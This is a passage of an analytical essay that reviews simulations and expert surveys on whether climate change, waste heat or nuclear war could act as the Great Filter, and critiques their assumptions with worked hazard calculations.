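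The outcome depends largely on γ, which measures how fast a full planet would warm relative to how fast its population grows. If γ is well above 1, warming halts population growth before the planet is full, and if it is well below 1, the planet fills up first. The best fit for Earth is 1.94.

| Simulated world | Carbon dioxide before industry | γ | Peak population as a share of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
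| Closer to its star than Earth | About 9 parts per million | 181 | 0.1% |
| Slightly farther out, with air much like Earth's | A few hundred | 2.7 | 53% |
| Farther out | About 5,500 | 0.25 | 89% |
| Farther out still | About 24,000 | 0.09 | Over 98% |

Because warming depends on how many times the carbon dioxide concentration doubles, a world that starts with 24,000 parts per million needs enormous emissions to change its temperature much. A world that starts with nine parts per million would overheat early in its industrial age, probably before its scientists discovered fission. But most land plants on Earth could not grow with so little carbon dioxide, so a civilisation may never arise there.

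Savitch and colleagues concluded that warming would cut growth short on most planets where complex life could arise. That conclusion depends heavily on which planets they included. They excluded worlds with more than 5,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide because high levels harm animals on Earth, but the model produces few climate problems on those worlds. They admit that nobody knows whether life elsewhere has the same limit.

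The model also can't show whether a civilisation would survive the warming. In it, carbon dioxide never leaves the air and nobody changes fuel, so the temperature keeps rising for as long as anyone is alive. Savitch and colleagues say they studied how the trouble starts and left the response for later work. Nor does anyone in the model choose to have fewer children, although this is the main reason population growth has slowed on Earth. The reported decline times are also milder than the word "collapse" suggests, because they measure how long the population takes to fall by 20% from its peak. When civilisations could tolerate 10 °C of warming, this took 384 years on average, and a society that declines by that much over that time has not met the Great Filter.

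### Growth that cannot continue

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the puzzle of why no civilisation has visibly filled the Galaxy assumes exponential growth, which a planet with finite mass and a constant supply of sunlight cannot support for long. Civilisations may therefore grow slowly or collapse, and either would explain why we see no sign of them. The !Kung San of the Kalahari show that intelligent people can live without constant expansion. The paper's main example of collapse was again Easter Island.

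The argument shows that silence does not prove humanity is alone, but slow growth would still fill the Galaxy. A civilisation that doubled its number of settled star systems only once every hundred million years would go from one system to a hundred billion in less than four billion years, and some planets are older than Earth by about that much. The argument therefore explains the silence only if growth stops almost completely in every civilisation.

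Haqq-Misra and Baum also allow for a civilisation that fills the Galaxy and then collapses everywhere, leaving ruins that nobody has found. This is harder to believe than the collapse of a civilisation on one planet. Settlements around different stars would not share a climate or a food supply, so a famine in one would not spread to the others. If their fates were even partly independent, some would probably survive.

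Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, proposed a different reason why growth must end. They started from research on cities, which found that some measures of a city's output grow faster than its population. In simplified form, the growth equation is

dN/dt = aNᵝ,

where N is the size of the system and a sets the pace. If β equals 1, growth is exponential, and N is always finite. If β is greater than 1, N reaches infinity at a definite date,

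t = 1/[a(β − 1)N₀ᵝ⁻¹],

where N₀ is the starting size. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must give before then. A major innovation can reset the clock, but each reset leaves less time until the next crisis. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet whose people are all connected online behaves like one giant city, and that the crises eventually come faster than anyone can innovate. The civilisation then either burns out or recognises the danger and gives up growth for stability, which they call homeostatic awakening.

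Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that their idea has no evidence yet and rests on several assumptions, including that the equation for cities also describes a whole planet. A similar equation has already failed one test. Heinz von Foerster's group fitted a population curve that corresponds to a β of about 2, but world population departed from it decades ago with neither a burnout nor a collective decision to stop growing. Wong and Bartlett consider only those two outcomes and leave out this third one, in which growth slows through many separate family choices.

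### Waste heat

Thermodynamics sets the firmest of these limits. Nearly all the energy a society uses ends up as heat, whatever the source, and a planet can shed extra heat only by becoming warmer. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculated that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

A rough calculation shows why. People use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. A runaway greenhouse would need about 42 watts per square metre more than Earth now absorbs. Waste heat would supply that when energy use reached about 1,100 times today's level. If g is the yearly growth rate, that takes

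t = ln(1,100)/ln(1 + g)

years, which is about 700 years at 1% and about 270 at 2.6%. Serious warming would come much sooner. Waste heat would match the effect of doubling carbon dioxide after about 460 years at 1% growth.

Switching to sunlight does not remove the limit. Solar panels and windmills add little heat because they mostly use energy that the planet would have absorbed anyway. But if energy use grew 1% a year, in less than 900 years people would need all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and growth on the planet would have to stop.

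Waste heat rules out endless growth in energy use on one planet, but a civilisation could stop that growth without disaster. The heat radiates away to space, so the warming would fade once people used less energy, whereas carbon dioxide would stay in the air for many thousands of years. People would also notice the heat long before it became deadly, and the cost of cooling would discourage further growth. A civilisation could also build its most energy-intensive industries off the planet, which would make settlement of space more likely.

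### Sixty years or 18,600

In *Avoiding the Great Filter*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated how long civilisation would last before nuclear war or climate change ended it. The average was 60 years for nuclear war and 193 years for climate change. They count a civilisation as destroyed when it can no longer send signals between the stars, which is closer to becoming undetectable than to going extinct. However, they often write as if it meant extinction.

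In the nuclear simulation, the chance that civilisation ends in a given year depends only on the total explosive power of the world's weapons. Jiang and colleagues measured this power in 20-kilotonne bombs, each able to kill people over ten square kilometres. They assumed that the end would be certain at about 5.2 million such bombs (N₀), enough to cover the world's land. They also chose a number N* at which a war would cause nuclear winter. Their conditions fix the yearly probability as

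P(N) = ∫₀ᴺ f(n) dn, where f(n) is proportional to (N₀ − n)(n − N*)².

The simulation started with the 12,705 warheads that existed in 2022. Each year the arsenal grew or shrank by a small random percentage, and a random draw determined whether civilisation ended. The simulation ran 100,000 times for each setting, with each run capped at 20,000 years.

Jiang and colleagues did not know the average yield of the warheads or how much explosive power would cause nuclear winter, so they tried many values. These are some of the average survival times, in years:

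| Average yield per warhead | Nuclear winter at 100 megatonnes | At 3,000 megatonnes | At 10,000 megatonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotonnes | 5,001 | 14,207 | 18,636 |
| 500 kilotonnes | 1,159 | 7,937 | 17,043 |
| 1 megatonne | 58 | 262 | 11,846 |

The headline figure of 60 years rests on the most pessimistic assumptions, an average yield of one megatonne and the lowest threshold for nuclear winter. Real warheads are mostly much smaller. Those on American land-based missiles yield 300 to 335 kilotonnes, and the most common American submarine warhead yields about 90. Some Russian missiles carry warheads of up to 800 kilotonnes, but many Russian warheads are far less powerful, and few weapons of a megatonne or more remain. An average of 300 kilotonnes is therefore probably too high, yet it raises survival to between 5,000 and 18,600 years. The highest figures are also underestimates under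 the model's own rules, because the 20,000-year limit cuts off the longest runs. The starting total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which make up about a fifth of the world's warheads today.

The results for smaller warheads are no more reliable as forecasts, because the curve behind them makes little sense. The size of a warhead affects how much damage a war would do, but has little effect on whether leaders will start one. The curve combines the two into one probability and ignores crises, alliances and false alarms. An average survival of 60 years implies a yearly risk of about 1.7% that civilisation ends, which is higher than the 1.55% risk of a nuclear war of any size in Alfano's most pessimistic case.

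The Cold War offers a simple test of Jiang and colleagues' formula. With the peak arsenal of 1986, an average yield of one megatonne and the lowest threshold, the formula gives a chance of about 60% that civilisation would have ended that year. Stockpiles were nearly as large for several years before and after, so by this formula survival would have been very unlikely.

The climate simulation uses an even simpler rule. The yearly chance that civilisation ends is zero until warming reaches 2 °C, and then rises in a straight line to 99% at 12 °C:

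P = 0.099 × (ΔT − 2),

where ΔT is the warming in degrees. At 3 °C, the chance is 9.9% a year, so half of all civilisations would be gone within seven years. Nothing in the research on harvests, heat or migration supports such a figure. Governments chose 2 °C as a limit for policy, and it does not mark a point where societies start to fail. Jiang and colleagues justify 12 °C by the heat and humidity that people can survive, arguing that many regions would become uninhabitable. But Canada and Siberia would still be cool enough to live in, and a civilisation does not need every region.

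The figure of 193 years doesn't seem to follow from these rules. Jiang and colleagues extended past temperatures into the future without any slowing, and warming passed 2 °C in 2054. If it then continued at 0.03 °C a year, the average civilisation would end 23 years later, around 2077. That is about 55 years after the simulation's start in 2022, close to the nuclear figure of 60 years. A result of 193 years would make sense if the count began in 1880, the first year of the temperature record. This is only a guess, because Jiang and colleagues state that all the simulations count from the present, but the comparison of 60 years with 193 is not reliable.

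Their asteroid result has a similar problem. They used the higher of two known asteroids' impact probabilities as the annual chance of an impact, which gave an average survival of 1,754 years. That matches the asteroid Bennu's total chance of hitting Earth by 2300, roughly 1 in 1,750, so they appear to have treated a risk spread over centuries as an annual one.

Like *Avoiding the Great Filter*, the 2020 study *Deforestation and world population sustainability* turns such assumptions into odds. It concluded that civilisation has less than a 10% chance of avoiding collapse, even in its most optimistic scenario, and probably only two to four decades left. Because it assumed that population growth and forest loss continue at constant rates, the result is a warning about what would happen if nobody changed course, and does not estimate how likely that is.

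### Civilisations that stop and start

Most of these models end when a civilisation collapses. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Celia Blanco and colleagues instead let it recover after each collapse. They simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, running each 200 times with slightly different numbers.

Each simulated future starts with a stock of resources, which shrinks by a fixed amount each year while technology improves by a fixed amount. A civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades, after which a fraction of the original stock returns and growth resumes. Its duty cycle is the share of time it is active.

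| Future | Starting stock | Used per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Average collapses | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | None in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 38% |

The last row shows how directly the inputs determine the outputs. A stock of 600 lasts 240 years at 2.5 a year. After the first collapse, the civilisation is dormant for 100 years and then gets back a tenth of its stock, which lasts only 24 years. The cycle repeats, and the active periods add up to about 38% of the thousand years. If no random disasters strike, the active share in the long run is

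D = A/(A + d), where A = fR/u.

Here R is the original stock, f is the fraction that returns, u is the amount used per year and d is the length of the dormant period. For Living with the Land this gives 19%, so the 38% would shrink further if the simulation ran longer.

Blanco and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and found that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources that returns after a collapse usually mattered most. The formula also explains this result, since both quantities control how long each active period lasts. The exception was a future called Sword of Damocles, where the yearly chance of disaster mattered most. Its resources would last 1,600 years, so only a random disaster could cause a collapse within the simulation.

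The ranking of resource use above disasters is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how widely they varied each quantity. They let resource use vary 25-fold but capped the chance of disaster at 0.5% a year. Alfano's pessimistic estimate for nuclear war alone is three times that cap. A higher cap would have made disasters matter more.

Blanco and colleagues say that the values are assumptions, chosen to fit descriptions of each future. Some choices are odd. They describe Living with the Land as a low-impact society that respects ecological limits, yet it uses resources faster than any of the others, including Wild West, a deregulated and competitive society. The Golden Age uses no resources and faces no disasters, so it could not have collapsed, and its perfect record is no evidence that egalitarian societies are safe.

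For the Great Filter, the model's most important rule is that civilisations always recover from collapse, whether war or overuse caused it. Each collapse, even the seventh, returns the same fraction of the original stock, so the model leaves out the permanent depletion of coal and ores. It can show how often a society that always recovers would be silent, but not whether real societies would recover.

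Intermittent activity also does less to explain the Great Silence than Blanco and colleagues suggest. Even if every civilisation were active only 38% of the time, the number that astronomers could detect at a given moment would fall by a factor of less than three. The chance that two such civilisations are active at once is about 14%, but that is still a small correction when the filter has to account for many powers of ten. Satellites and long-lived industrial gases could also stay visible during the dormant periods.

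### Is ecological danger more universal than nuclear rivalry?

Biosphere damage looks like a better candidate than nuclear war for a filter that works everywhere, because any industrial species has to use energy but only some may divide into rival states with nuclear weapons. In *Earth as a Hybrid Planet*, Frank, Kleidon and Alberti (2017) argued that the laws of thermodynamics hold on all planets, so other civilisations must have met similar feedbacks, unless the chance that such a civilisation arises is below about one in 10²² per habitable planet. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) suggests that energy use may warm planets wherever civilisations keep growing.

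Under the laws of physics, any use of energy affects a planet, and endless growth on one planet is impossible. Dangerous climate change from carbon dioxide does not follow from these laws alone, because it also requires fuel to burn, oxygen to burn it in, and air that does not already hold a great deal of the gas. A planet with little coal might escape the problem, though its people might also find it harder to build an industry. The damage also depends on how long a society burns fuel before it finds something cleaner, which physics does not determine.

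How easily a species can build nuclear weapons also depends on its planet's history. Of the two main forms of natural uranium, only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of the uranium on Earth and decays much faster than the other form. If humans had evolved two billion years later, its share would have been about 0.14%. Reactors could not have run on natural uranium, as the first ones did, and enriching it for a bomb would have taken much more work. A species that arose two billion years before us would have had uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, making both power stations and weapons easier to build.

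Even if every civilisation damages its biosphere, only those that never recover count towards the filter. In all the simulations that let a civilisation change its behaviour or recover, some civilisations last, whereas a filter must stop virtually all of them. Nuclear rivalry may be rarer than biosphere damage, but it leaves far less time to correct a mistake. Still, the civilisations that switch late in Frank's simulations show that even the decades a warming planet allows may not be enough.

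## Expert estimates of the two risks compared

The simulated survival times depend on rules that the modellers chose. Other researchers have asked people to estimate how likely the disasters are. These estimates concern humanity over the next few decades or the next century, so they are weak evidence about other civilisations. Still, they are the closest thing available to a common scale for comparing nuclear war and environmental damage.

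### Where the figures come from

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes guessed the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported median answers of 30% for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people, 10% for ones that kill at least a billion and 1% for ones that cause human extinction. The survey had no question about the environment, though several respondents wrote in climate disasters and ecological crises. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

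In *Global Challenges*, a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong reviewed twelve dangers. Drawing on published assessments, they considered whether each could have an "infinite impact", meaning the end of human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They gave nuclear war a 0.005% chance of causing one within 100 years, and extreme climate change a 0.01% chance within 200 years. They gave no such figure for ecological catastrophe.

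AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports the estimates Toby Ord made for *The Precipice* from his own weighing of the evidence. He put the chance of nuclear war ending humanity within a century at about 1 in 1,000, and gave climate change and other environmental damage the same odds each. Ord meant these figures to show only the right order of magnitude. Most of his total risk of one in six came from AI and engineered pandemics.

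In *The Precipice Revisited* (early 2024), Ord revised both judgements without giving new odds. He thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were following a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed and the IPCC had narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. For the Great Filter, the sensitivity finding might hold on similar planets elsewhere because it is a matter of physics, but another civilisation might not match humanity's progress on emissions. A commenter on the forum version objected that the IPCC now expects more harm at a given temperature, which could cancel the reduction in risk.

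Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He had not rated nuclear war higher in 2020 partly because he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, though larger arsenals might change that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 to try to replace individual judgement with organised argument. The participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, joined teams, tried to persuade each other and then revised their forecasts. Since nobody could collect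 a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded good arguments, accuracy on intermediate questions and correct guesses of what other participants would say, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the results for nuclear weapons. For climate change, participants forecast how much warming would occur, and the institute has no matching figures for deaths.

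For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public. The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies. Most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

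| Source | Event | Time span | Nuclear war | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | At least a billion deaths | By 2100 | 10% | Not asked |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% | Not asked |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 100 years for war, 200 for climate | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% for climate, 0.1% for other damage |
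| Halstead, 2022 | Extinction from direct effects of warming | No end date | Not covered | Below 0.001% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 forecasts, published 2023 | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | 8% (experts), 4% (superforecasters) | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 forecasts, published 2023 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.55% (experts), 0.074% (superforecasters) | Not asked |
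| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Over ten million deaths within five years | By 2045 | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) | Not asked |

Newer sources add little. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announces a talk on the same 5% and 1% estimates. In August 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2%, but that figure covers every cause.

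The gaps in the last column make any comparison uneven. Surveys have repeatedly included questions about nuclear war, probably because a question can specify a war's date and death toll. Ecological decline has no such date or death toll, so the few figures for it come from single authors.

### Where experts and superforecasters part

The tournament's nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction seven times as likely. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that the experts expect roughly 1 in 15 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters roughly 1 in 54. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

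In the teams' written arguments, some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some also suspected that arms control campaigners had produced much of the research on nuclear winter. Several pointed out that a great-power war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive on remote islands and in the Arctic.

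Forecasters also disagreed about how to use the historical record. Some counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, because the bombs of 1945 killed far fewer than 10% of humanity, and others counted one or two hostile uses. Under the rule of three, an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly probability below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 77 years the limit is 3.9%, which is too loose to help much. One team reported that the choice of base rate changed the answer tenfold or more.

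In the 2024 study, the experts' median estimate was five times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the superforecasters' ran from 0.15% to 2.3%. The two groups held similar views about deterrence, disarmament and the risk of escalation, so the gap between their medians probably comes from how they convert those views into probabilities.

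The tournament's experts were not a random sample. According to commenters on the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in extinction. About half of the experts dropped out. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that their general outlook shaped their answers as well as their knowledge of each danger.

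Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The groups' records on short-term questions do not settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but both overestimated improvements in climate technology, which is a reason for some caution about forecasts that rely on cheap clean energy.

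### The ranking depends on the outcome

Warming now causes about 370,000 heat deaths a year, while nuclear attacks have killed nobody since 1945. The two risks look closer when expected deaths from future nuclear wars are included. If there is a 4% chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 800 million people by 2100, the expected toll is at least 32 million, or about 410,000 a year. Experts put the chance at 8%, which doubles the expected toll.

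Nuclear war is clearly more likely than warming to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, because warming acts too slowly. Warming could be the more likely cause of unrecoverable collapse, because it would long outlast a nuclear winter. Hardly anyone has estimated the probability of such a collapse separately, although it matters as much to the Great Filter as extinction does.

Estimates disagree on which risk is more likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Ord rated the two equally. Pamlin and Armstrong gave climate change twice the probability of nuclear war, but over a period twice as long, so the yearly rates are the same. Halstead's upper limit for climate change is at least 74 times lower than the superforecasters' figure for nuclear extinction, but it covers only direct effects. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that any such probability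 must account for the event's severity. For example, the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people counts some outcomes as extinction even though the survivors might be numerous enough to repopulate the Earth, and it excludes a world where millions survive but can never rebuild industry.

A danger can also do its harm indirectly, by making some other disaster more likely or harder to survive. Let d be the chance that a danger causes an existential catastrophe directly, p the chance that the danger happens at all, and x the amount by which it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Its total contribution is roughly

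d + px.

Alfano's moderate hazard gives about a 31% chance of nuclear war in a century. If a war raised the other risks by one percentage point, nuclear war's indirect contribution would be 0.31%, about three times Ord's figure for the direct risk. Biosphere damage is already happening, so its probability is practically 1, and raising the other risks by only half a point would contribute 0.5%. Both increases are illustrative, and I have no better estimates of them.

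### Each danger as a cause of the other

Warming could most plausibly help to start a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, through a dispute over their shared rivers. The 2024 study allows a rough calculation. The median expert gave a 20% chance of fighting between them that would kill more than 500 people in a year before 2030, and thought such fighting would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 40%, from 5% to 7%. For the average to remain 5%, the risk without the fighting must be 4.5%. If water shortages doubled the chance of fighting to 40%, the overall risk would be

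0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 4.5% = 5.5%.

So a large effect of climate on one conflict would raise the total risk by about a tenth. Even that estimate may be too high, because Williams and colleagues asked how news of the fighting would change people's forecasts, and such news could also signal worse relations in general. But warming could strain several rivalries at once.

Efforts to prevent warming might also add a little to the danger. Nuclear power replaces coal, but it also spreads skills and materials that can help a state build weapons. Specialists disagree about how much this matters, and the study asked participants for their views on this and three other disputed issues.

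A nuclear war would damage the biosphere further, and existing damage would worsen the famine that followed the war. The war would also cut carbon emissions by wrecking industry, though survivors might burn whatever coal and wood they could reach.

Surveys probably understate the environment's share in these combined disasters. If a drought led to a nuclear war and the war to a famine, every death would count as nuclear under the tournament's question, because nuclear weapons were the immediate cause.

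### Whether the numbers mean anything

Numerical estimates are at least clearer than verbal ones. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%, but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

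Forecasts about nuclear weapons have also passed some tests. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not changes to borders. Estimates of the yearly chance of war fall within a fairly narrow range. The experts' 5% by 2045 works out at about 0.24% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% at about 0.05%. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, close to Alfano's moderate estimate of 0.38%.

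In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the length of time that humans have survived to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which gives a tighter limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. Seth Baum cautions that modern civilisation may be more vulnerable to natural disasters than early humans were.

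The same reasoning puts only a weak limit on the risk from nuclear war, because the record is so short. If nuclear war had a 2.8% chance of causing extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving the past 81 years. That annual risk is about 2,800 times Ord's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that past events cannot be used to quantify the probability of the most severe catastrophes, because none has happened.

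Humanity's survival to 2100 would also do little to show which group was right. It would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% over the experts' 0.55% by a factor of only 1.005. Favouring it by a factor of ten would require about 480 Earths to survive the century.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the evidence does. According to a comment on the announcement of the tournament's results, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested that. Estimates can also change quickly. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. In 2024 a different group's medians for deliberate, mistaken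 and accidental detonations by 2030 added up to 0.65%. Fear of escalation in Ukraine had eased and there was less time left, but those changes hardly seem to justify a sixfold drop.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, found that no published estimate of extinction risk used a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 claims about 13 kinds of danger and were more hopeful. They think setting priorities requires numbers, and that better estimates exist than the badly made ones researchers keep citing. Two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Beard and colleagues favour structured methods such as the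 Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. The tournament worked in a similar way and its participants still disagreed, so these methods do not guarantee agreement.

Beard and colleagues rated arguments from the Great Filter very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They knew of only one attempt, in an unpublished paper, to use such an argument to estimate the probability of human extinction. But they accepted that these arguments could shape a person's starting belief, which matters more than usual when there is so little evidence to correct it.

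The estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war deserve some trust, at least to within a factor of ten. The extinction estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%, and mostly reflect opinions about nuclear winter and recovery. But a Great Filter has to stop nearly every civilization, so we can use even very rough estimates to test whether either danger is strong enough to be one.

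### Turning an estimate into a filter

Suppose that a filter lets through one civilisation in a million. If H is the total hazard over the whole dangerous period, the pass probability is exp(−H), so

H = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

At a constant yearly hazard h, the cumulative hazard reaches 13.8 after 13.8/h years. Alfano's moderate estimate of h, based on Cold War close calls, is 0.00376. At that rate, a civilisation would have to stay exposed for about 3,700 years if every war permanently ended civilisation, or about 370,000 years if only one war in a hundred did.

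| Estimate | Chance of a final disaster per year | Years to leave one civilisation in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Alfano, every war final | 0.38% | 3,700 |
| Alfano, one war in 100 final | 0.0038% | 370,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, nuclear extinction | 0.011% | 130,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, nuclear extinction | 0.0071% | 195,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, nuclear extinction | 0.00095% | 1.5 million |
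| Ord, nuclear war or climate change | 0.001% | 1.4 million |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, nuclear war or climate change | 0.00005% | 28 million |

H would have to reach about 51 to account for the 22 powers of ten that the whole filter may need. That would take about 13,500 years at Alfano's moderate hazard, if no civilization recovered from a war, and about five million years at Ord's estimate of the risk.

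If the danger lasts only 300 years, none of these estimates implies a strong filter. Under Alfano's moderate hazard, 32% of civilisations would avoid war altogether and so survive. About 98% would survive at the tournament experts' extinction risk, and 99.7% at Ord's. The tournament experts' estimate would have to be about 650 times too low for nuclear extinction to stop all but one civilisation in a million in that time.

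Even at Ord's odds, only about one in 22,000 civilisations would survive a million years, though 90% would survive 10,000.

To act as the filter over a million years, a danger would have to stay almost constant. If a yearly hazard h shrinks continuously at a rate r, its total over all time is h/r, and a total of 13.8 leaves a one in a million chance of survival. At Alfano's moderate hazard, with every war final, the total reaches 13.8 only if the hazard takes about 2,500 years or more to halve. At Ord's odds, halving would have to take nearly a million years. A civilisation that reduced the hazard faster than that would keep a better than one in a million chance of surviving indefinitely. Such a reduction is not guaranteed, and the hazard could also rise as weapons improve. The superforecasters seem to have expected a rise, since their medians imply that the yearly chance of nuclear extinction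 will be about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030.

Biosphere damage fits this calculation less well. Fossil fuel runs out, or people stop burning it, so the period in which a civilisation could overheat its planet probably lasts a few centuries. That makes it more like a one-time risk than an annual one. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 were the total risk over that period, 99.9% of civilisations would get through it. Damage from land use and waste heat could continue for longer, but a society can change course on both.

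Uncertainty about the hazard is a better reason for concern than the estimates themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all civilisations face Alfano's moderate hazard, with every war ending a civilisation for good, and a 90% chance that they all face Ord's. The average chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 81%. But because all civilisations face the same hazard, there is a 10% chance that practically none survives that long. Finding no signs of other civilisations would raise that 10%, though not by much for someone who doubts that other civilisations ever arose.

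The long periods in the table would also give a civilisation time to settle elsewhere. A society that survived for 100,000 years with advanced technology would have had many chances to do so, and a few self-sufficient settlements would protect it from a war or a ruined climate at home. If it never left, whatever kept it there would explain the empty sky as much as the war that finally destroyed it.
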